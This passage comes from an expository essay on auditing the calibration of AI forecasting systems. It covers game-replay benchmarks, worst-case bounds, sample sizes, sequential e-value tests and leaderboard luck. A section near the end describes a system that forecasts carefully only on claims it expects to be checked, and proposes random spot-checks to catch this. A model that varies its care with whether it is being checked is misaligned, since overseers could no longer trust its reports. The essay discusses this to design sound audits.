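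FutureSearch instead tells its system to imagine advising someone who is about to decide. FutureSearch considers the forecasts reliable only when a specific person makes the decision, supplies the background, decides soon and can't easily reverse the choice. These restrictions are sensible because they limit how much the decision can reveal about the world. But FutureSearch judges the method by reading the system's reasoning, and supports it with the system's record on ordinary questions. That record supports the method only if performance on ordinary questions carries over to these forecasts, which is in doubt here, and FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the claim that it does.

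### Replaying a game

In a computer game, an auditor can observe what would have happened otherwise. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The researchers stop each of 11 games at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report with tables, a history and maps. One question is whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The software then continues the game and scores the forecasts, so a "long-range" question resolves in minutes instead of decades.

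To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing and continued from there. In one trial they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models made forecasts with and without being told about the change. On average, each model predicted the altered game more accurately when told about the change.

This shows that the models could use the information, but not that they judged the size of the effect correctly. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with a meaningless condition and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". But always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, which is much better than 0.360. If Lee and colleagues scored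 those forecasts against the altered game, Claude Opus 4.5 badly misjudged the change.

The games also provide rare evidence on the calibration of long-range forecasts. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. The base-rate term of the score can't exceed 0.25, so a score of 0.287 means calibration error exceeded discrimination by at least 0.037. Forecasts at 150 turns were therefore typically at least 19 percentage points from the observed frequencies, whereas the score at 30 turns is compatible with good calibration. With only 11 games, a few unusual wars could explain part of this difference.

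Forecasts of quantities had a similar problem. Models had to give an amount of gold that a treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, but at 180 to 210 turns, about half of the treasuries fell below it. The forecasts probably assumed steady growth and gave too little weight to wars and collapses.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to the real world. Models that did well in the game also tended to do well on ForecastBench's data questions, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210. But more capable models do better on most tests, and a similar ranking doesn't mean similar calibration. Freeciv also has fixed rules and computer players that follow scripts, while real governments change the rules and react to forecasts. A model can learn what a republic does in Freeciv from the manual, but it has to estimate the effect of a new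 law.

Astral Codex Ten makes a more modest case for using the game Freeciv, arguing that ordinary, conditional and causal questions may differ in difficulty by about as much there as in reality. This is plausible but untested. The game is more convincing as a way to find faults, because if a model can't account for wars in Freeciv, an auditor has good reason to doubt its forecasts for 2050. A good result would be weaker evidence that those forecasts are reliable, because the real world is harder to predict.

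Lee and colleagues propose continuing each saved game many times with different random numbers and comparing each forecast with how often the event happens, but they haven't done this yet. If Komi passed 25 cities in 70 of 100 continuations, a forecast of 40% would be clearly wrong. Nobody can check a single real-world forecast this way, because history runs only once.

### A general skill or a habit

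Some experiments suggest that calibration is a general skill. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model on forecasting questions also improved its calibration on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. *CHAIN* (2026) reports that a method for improving calibration kept its advantage on four sets of forecasting questions unlike those used to develop it. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, people without specialist knowledge were almost as well calibrated as the specialists, so knowing when one is unsure may not require much knowledge of the subject.

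A system may be well calibrated on checkable questions only because it has learned how often familiar kinds of question resolve Yes. For example, a system trained on thousands of questions about whether institutions will carry out announced plans within three months can learn that they seldom do. It would then be well calibrated on such questions without having learned anything about the next 25 years. The experiments on transfer can't rule this out, because they used only questions whose answers researchers could check quickly.

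Forecasts about AI show that a good record on most subjects may not extend to every subject. In March 2023, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on AI questions, slightly worse than the 0.232 it would have got by giving each one the average frequency of Yes. There were only a few dozen AI questions, and Metaculus' own weighted combination of the same people's forecasts did much better, at 0.168. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts dispute this pattern, and forecasts on Metaculus questions about AI milestones have, if anything, overestimated progress.

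Tetlock and colleagues describe a wider disagreement between "Meliorists", who would use records from the past 25 or 50 years to judge forecasts for the next 50 to 100, and "Skeptics", who expect that to give false reassurance. The Meliorists' best argument is that completely ignoring a good record would mean being certain that the future has nothing in common with the past. This is a good reason to prefer a system with a good record to one with a bad record, but it doesn't justify assuming that the system's 20% forecast for 2050 is calibrated. A single pandemic or war can also upset hundreds of long-range forecasts at once.

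An auditor can already test on a small scale whether calibration carries over, by checking whether a system that is calibrated on seven-day forecasts is also calibrated on 180-day forecasts and on topics left out of its training. If the system fails, the auditor has little reason to trust its forecasts for 2050. Passing is evidence about forecasts up to half a year ahead, but a 25-year forecast reaches 50 times as far.

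## What a partly resolved record can show

The auditor from the opening example has 1,000 forecasts of 80%, of which 300 have resolved, 240 of them Yes. The share of events that happen will be between 24%, if all 700 open questions resolve No, and 94%, if they all resolve Yes. The auditor can't narrow this range without an assumption about the open questions. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds, and Charles Manski developed them for problems such as surveys in which some people don't answer.

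### What the open questions could change

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of questions still open, here 70 percentage points. To know the final frequency to within 5 points either way, the auditor would need answers to at least 900 of the 1,000 questions.

Worst-case bounds can still prove overconfidence in extreme cases. If fewer than 100 of the first 300 questions had resolved Yes, the final share of Yes answers would stay below 80% even if every open question resolved Yes. But no result on 300 questions could prove that the forecasts were too low, because that would take more than 800 Yes answers.

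Narrower ranges need an assumption:

| Assumption about the 700 open questions | Final frequency |
|---|---|
| None | 24% to 94% |
| 400 of them will come true at a rate within 10 points of 80%; nothing about the other 300 | 52% to 90% |
| All 700 will come true at a rate within 10 points of 80% | 73% to 87% |
| All 700 will come true at a rate of exactly 80% | 80% |

The data are the same in every row, so only the assumption narrows the range. An auditor who reports "73% to 87%" therefore has to state and justify the assumption. An assumption of ten points may be reasonable for questions on the same subjects that fall due a month later, but it is much harder to defend for questions that have no answer because a government stopped publishing the figures.

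It also helps to report how wrong the assumption could be before the conclusion changes. For at least 70% of the 1,000 events to happen, about 66% of the open ones must happen, which is 14 points below the rate among the resolved ones. A reader who thinks the gap could be larger than that should reject the claim that the final frequency will be at least 70%.

The comparison rate has to be calculated from questions that were due. If, as before, 100 of the 240 Yes answers came early, then 140 of the 200 questions that were due resolved Yes, or 70%. If the other 800 questions eventually resolve Yes at a rate within 10 points of that, the final frequency will be between 62% and 78%. That range excludes 80%, which was the midpoint of the range based on all 300 answers.

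### How many answers are enough

The bounds concern these 1,000 forecasts. An auditor usually also wants to know how often the system's 80% forecasts come true in general, and then the resolved questions are only a sample. To estimate a rate p within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

n = p(1 − p)(1.96/m)²

independent answers. For a rate of 80% and a margin of 5 points, that is 246. The auditor needs a separate sample for each level of probability: about 384 answers for forecasts of 50%, and 73 for forecasts of 95%, where an error of 5 points would matter more.

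Forecasts are rarely independent, because many questions can depend on the same election or war. Suppose 20 questions depend on each such event, and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of 0.1. If one of two 80% forecasts comes true, the chance for the other rises to 82%, and if it fails, the chance drops to 72%. Even this small correlation multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the auditor needs about 713.

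If the 300 resolved forecasts were independent, they would estimate the rate to within about 4.5 points. If they came from 15 events with 20 questions each, they would be equivalent to only about 103 independent forecasts, and the margin would be about 7.7 points. Allowing for open questions that differ from the resolved ones by up to 10 points adds another 7 points to the margin, so the rate for this kind of forecast could be anywhere from about 65% to 95%.

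Asking more questions about the same events adds little. With a correlation of 0.1, the answers about one event never provide more information than ten independent answers, even if the system answers a thousand questions about it. The auditor would need at least 25 separate events to match 246 independent answers. Nobody knows the correlation exactly, and estimating it also takes many events. The auditor should at least group the questions by event before seeing any answers.

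### Why small samples look miscalibrated

Calibration error is never negative, so chance deviations above and below the forecast don't cancel out. If ten events each have an 80% chance, usually seven, eight or nine of them happen, and both seven and nine count as errors even if every forecast was correctly set at 80%.

The size of this effect follows from Murphy's formula. In a bin of n calibrated forecasts of p, the squared gap between p and the observed frequency averages p(1 − p)/n. The bin's weight is n/N, where N is the number of forecasts in the record. The n cancels, and adding up the bins gives:

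Calibration error expected by chance = (1/N) Σ p<sub>k</sub>(1 − p<sub>k</sub>)

With ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and 300 forecasts, a perfectly calibrated system will score about 0.0056, equivalent to a typical gap of 7.5 points. Using 20 bins doubles the score. A new system with 100 resolved forecasts will score about 0.017 and an old one with 1,000 about 0.0017, even if both are perfect, so an uncorrected comparison favours whichever system has the longer record. (The Brier score doesn't have this problem, since luck inflates discrimination by nearly the same amount.)

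To correct for the effect, the auditor can subtract q(1 − q)/(n − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where q is the observed frequency. If seven of ten 80% forecasts come true, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.023. The result is negative because the gap is smaller than chance would typically produce.

The results of formal tests can also depend on the bins. Medical researchers often check risk predictions with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed counts in each bin. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. For a single prediction method, different natural choices of bins gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have obtained almost any result by choosing the bins.

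### Checking after every answer

An auditor of a live system will want to test the record as answers arrive, but ordinary significance tests are designed to be run once. At the 5% level, a single test gives a false alarm for 5% of calibrated systems. Testing at ten evenly spaced points raises that rate to about 19%, and with unlimited testing a false alarm is eventually certain.

Waiting until a fixed date to test forecasts can also hide errors. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, imagine a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If the model's forecasts are too high for six months and too low for the next six, the errors may cancel out and go undetected in the full-year test.

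Their solution uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It works like a bet against the system at the system's own odds. For a yes-or-no forecast of p, the auditor chooses a rival probability q. According to Henzi and colleagues, the stake is multiplied by q/p after a Yes and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a No.

Suppose the system forecasts 80% every time, and the auditor suspects that the true rate is 60%. A Yes multiplies the stake by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and a No by 0.4/0.2, or 2. If 80% is right, the average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. Starting with a stake of 1, the bets might go like this:

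| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stake | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 3.38 | 6.75 | 13.50 | 10.13 | 20.25 |

After the tenth answer the stake exceeds 20, so the auditor can reject calibration at the 5% level. If the system is calibrated, the stake has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the betting goes on. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every answer and stop at any time.

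A poor choice of q makes the test slower but not invalid. If the true rate is 60%, betting on 60% takes about 30 answers on average to reach 20. If the true rate is 70%, the same bet takes several hundred, whereas betting on 70% would take a little over 100. The auditor can change q after each answer, as long as they choose it before seeing the next one. An auditor who doesn't know whether the forecasts are too high or too low can split the stake between two bets, as *Bet on Features* (2026) does for forecasts of quantities.

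The auditor must not choose the order of the questions after seeing the answers. With five Yes and five No answers, the stake ends at 7.6 in any order. But if the auditor entered the five No answers first, the stake would reach 32 along the way, and the auditor could claim a rejection. Entering answers as questions resolve would also be a mistake, because early Yes answers would come first. Ordering the questions by scheduled resolution date is fair, as long as the auditor holds early answers until their scheduled dates.

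Multiplying the stakes also assumes that the system could have known the earlier answers when it made each later forecast, or that those answers were irrelevant to the later forecast. Neither assumption holds when 20 forecasts from the same day depend on one election. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, even if they are related, so the auditor can average the 20 results for that election and multiply only across unrelated events.

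Forecasts made every month for a year ahead overlap in a similar way. Arnold and colleagues split them into 12 sequences, one for each calendar month in which forecasts are made. They multiply within each sequence and average across the sequences. To let the auditor stop at any time, they average the highest stake each sequence has reached and multiply the threshold by e × ln 12. At the 5% level, this raises the threshold from 20 to 135.

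*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applies these methods to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, made one to 12 months ahead. Calibration failed mostly in distinct episodes. One family of statistical models was badly overconfident in the United States during the global financial crisis and in the euro area during the inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests on the full period often missed such failures. An AI system with a good average record could have the same weakness, and a record from a calm year wouldn't reveal it.

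A system may be miscalibrated even if the auditor's stake stays low, because the auditor may have bet in the wrong direction or had too few resolved forecasts. Some monitors can't detect constant errors. The one in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) raises an alarm only when calibration changes, so it would not flag a system whose 80% forecasts had always come true 60% of the time.

### Passing without knowing anything

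A forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can show excellent calibration, even over a long and fully resolved record. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can ruin the calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Rain then follows every forecast of 40% and never follows one of 60%. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, some strategy will bring forecasts and frequencies as close together as desired in the long run, whatever Nature does.

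*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof. A forecaster who knew how Nature would choose the outcomes, including any random element, could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted value and end up almost perfectly calibrated. Every strategy Nature could use therefore has a good reply. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, then implies that one randomised strategy does well against all of them.

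Stricter tests don't solve the problem. An auditor could catch a forecaster who misses simple patterns by checking calibration separately on even and odd days, or on days after rain. But Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster without knowledge can pass any test that ends after a fixed number of questions and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities. An e-value test with a final date meets both conditions.

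This result does limited damage to an audit because the strategy requires seeing each answer before making the next forecast. A system that makes 1,000 forecasts on one day gets no such feedback, so nothing guarantees that it will be calibrated without knowledge. The result matters most for systems that answer short-range questions every day. A developer could adjust their forecasts until the record looked good, but the adjustment wouldn't help with a question about 2050.

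A simple version of this adjustment also improves forecasts that contain real knowledge. Whenever a system forecasts 80%, the developer replaces that number with the share of its earlier 80% forecasts that came true. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that this eventually removes the penalty for miscalibration from the Brier score while keeping the information in the original forecasts. The paper also shows that calibration is still useful, because someone who always takes the best action according to calibrated forecasts could not, in the long run, have done better by consistently treating "80%" as some other number.

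The auditor can test whether a forecaster knows anything by comparing its Brier score with a rival's on the same questions, even though nobody knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra also describe a test that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each of a rival's forecasts. For instance, it looks at the days when one forecaster said 50% and the rival said 90%. A forecaster that knows nothing can't reliably pass, because it doesn't know the rival's forecasts in advance.

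### When the boldest guess wins

Comparisons create a different problem when many systems compete. Paleka and colleagues illustrate it with a hidden coin toss that influences every question in a contest. If the coin lands one way, each event has a two-thirds chance of happening, and if it lands the other way, each has a one-third chance. The coin could stand for a presidential election that affects a year of questions about US policy. Before the election, the honest forecast for every event is 50%. These are the expected logarithmic scores per question, where lower is better:

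| Forecast for every question | If events turn out likely | If events turn out unlikely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins a long contest, because one of the bold forecasters has guessed the coin correctly. Choosing the top system on the leaderboard therefore means choosing one that will probably do worse next time.

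A calibration curve would mislead in the same way. If the events turn out to be likely, about 67% of them happen, so the forecaster who said 67% looks perfectly calibrated and the honest forecaster, who said 50%, looks 17 points too low. Using ten thousand questions would only make this result look more certain, because they all depend on the same coin flip.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new resolution dates, so that no single election affects them all. A forecaster who bets everything on one side of an even chance in each period has only about a 3% chance of guessing right five times out of five. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models bet like this, because the models aren't consistent enough to stick to one version of the future. But even without deliberate bets, if developers enter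 many systems with different biases, some will happen to lean the right way.

The system with the best score tends to have benefited from luck, even when the questions are unrelated. For this reason, Dominus corrected for multiple testing when comparing 527 sets of forecasts with the market. An auditor who chooses a system because of its score should measure its calibration on questions that were not used to choose it.

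### Claims that nobody was going to check

A system might forecast carefully only when it predicts that someone will check the answer. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If a developer trains a system on questions with quick, public answers, the training does not correct its errors on other questions. The resolved forecasts would then look good because they were the ones that someone could check.

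The auditor's best option is to pay to resolve a random sample of the unresolved questions. Suppose all 700 are past their dates, but resolving each one would take an expert several days of searching archives or company records. The auditor draws 50 at random and finds that 30 of the events (60%) happened. Allowing for sampling error, the rate among all 700 is probably between 47% and 73%. Adding the 240 known Yes answers puts the frequency for all 1,000 forecasts between 57% and 75%, so the system was overconfident.

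The auditor could settle the question with 50 answers chosen at random, but not with the 300 that were easily available. Random selection makes the 50 representative of the 700, so the auditor doesn't need to assume anything about how the two groups differ. If the experts failed to resolve ten of the 50, the auditor would have to try both Yes and No for those ten, and the range would widen again.

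The draw must happen after the system makes its forecasts, and the system must not be able to predict which claims will be drawn. Developers could use the same method in training. If each claim that takes a lot of work to check has a one-in-20 chance of being checked, and its score is multiplied by 20 when it is, the expected score is the same as if every claim were checked. Honest forecasts would then be the best strategy for these claims too, although the scores would be much noisier.

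However much auditors spend, they can't check today a forecast of an event due in 2040 or a claim about what would have happened without a treaty. If a system can distinguish such claims from those that are merely expensive to resolve, random checks give it no incentive to be careful with the uncheckable ones.

### What an auditor can sign

An audit report should claim only what its evidence supports. "The system is calibrated" could mean several of the claims below, which need very different amounts of evidence. Even on fully resolved questions, overall calibration is the weakest version of the claim. *Bet on Features* shows that a system can appear calibrated overall and still fail the stronger requirement of calibration within every group of cases.

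| Statement | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "These resolved forecasts show overconfidence: fewer of the events happened than the system forecast." | Checked answers and a count. The statement covers only these forecasts. |
| "The system tends to be overconfident on questions like these." | Questions selected by scheduled date, a margin of error that allows for shared events, and a test that stays valid if the auditor looked more than once. |
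| "The 1,000 forecasts are overconfident as a whole, although 700 are open." | Worst-case bounds that exclude 80%, or a stated and defended assumption about the open questions. |
| "The system's 80% forecasts of this kind are right to within 5 points." | About 246 independent answers, or about 713 with 20 questions on each event and a correlation of 0.1, and few open questions or a defended assumption about them. |
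| "The system is calibrated on every subject and at every horizon it covers." | Enough answers for each combination of subject and horizon. |
| "The system knows something about these events." | Better discrimination than a simple baseline or a rival on the same questions, over several separate periods. |
| "The system is calibrated on claims that are expensive to check." | A random sample of those claims, drawn after the forecasts and resolved at whatever cost. |
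| "The system's forecasts for 2050 are calibrated." | Answers in 2050. Until then, an argument that calibration carries over from shorter horizons. |
| "This system is calibrated on claims that never resolve." | No outcome can support this. Incoherent probabilities can disprove it, but coherent ones can't establish it. |
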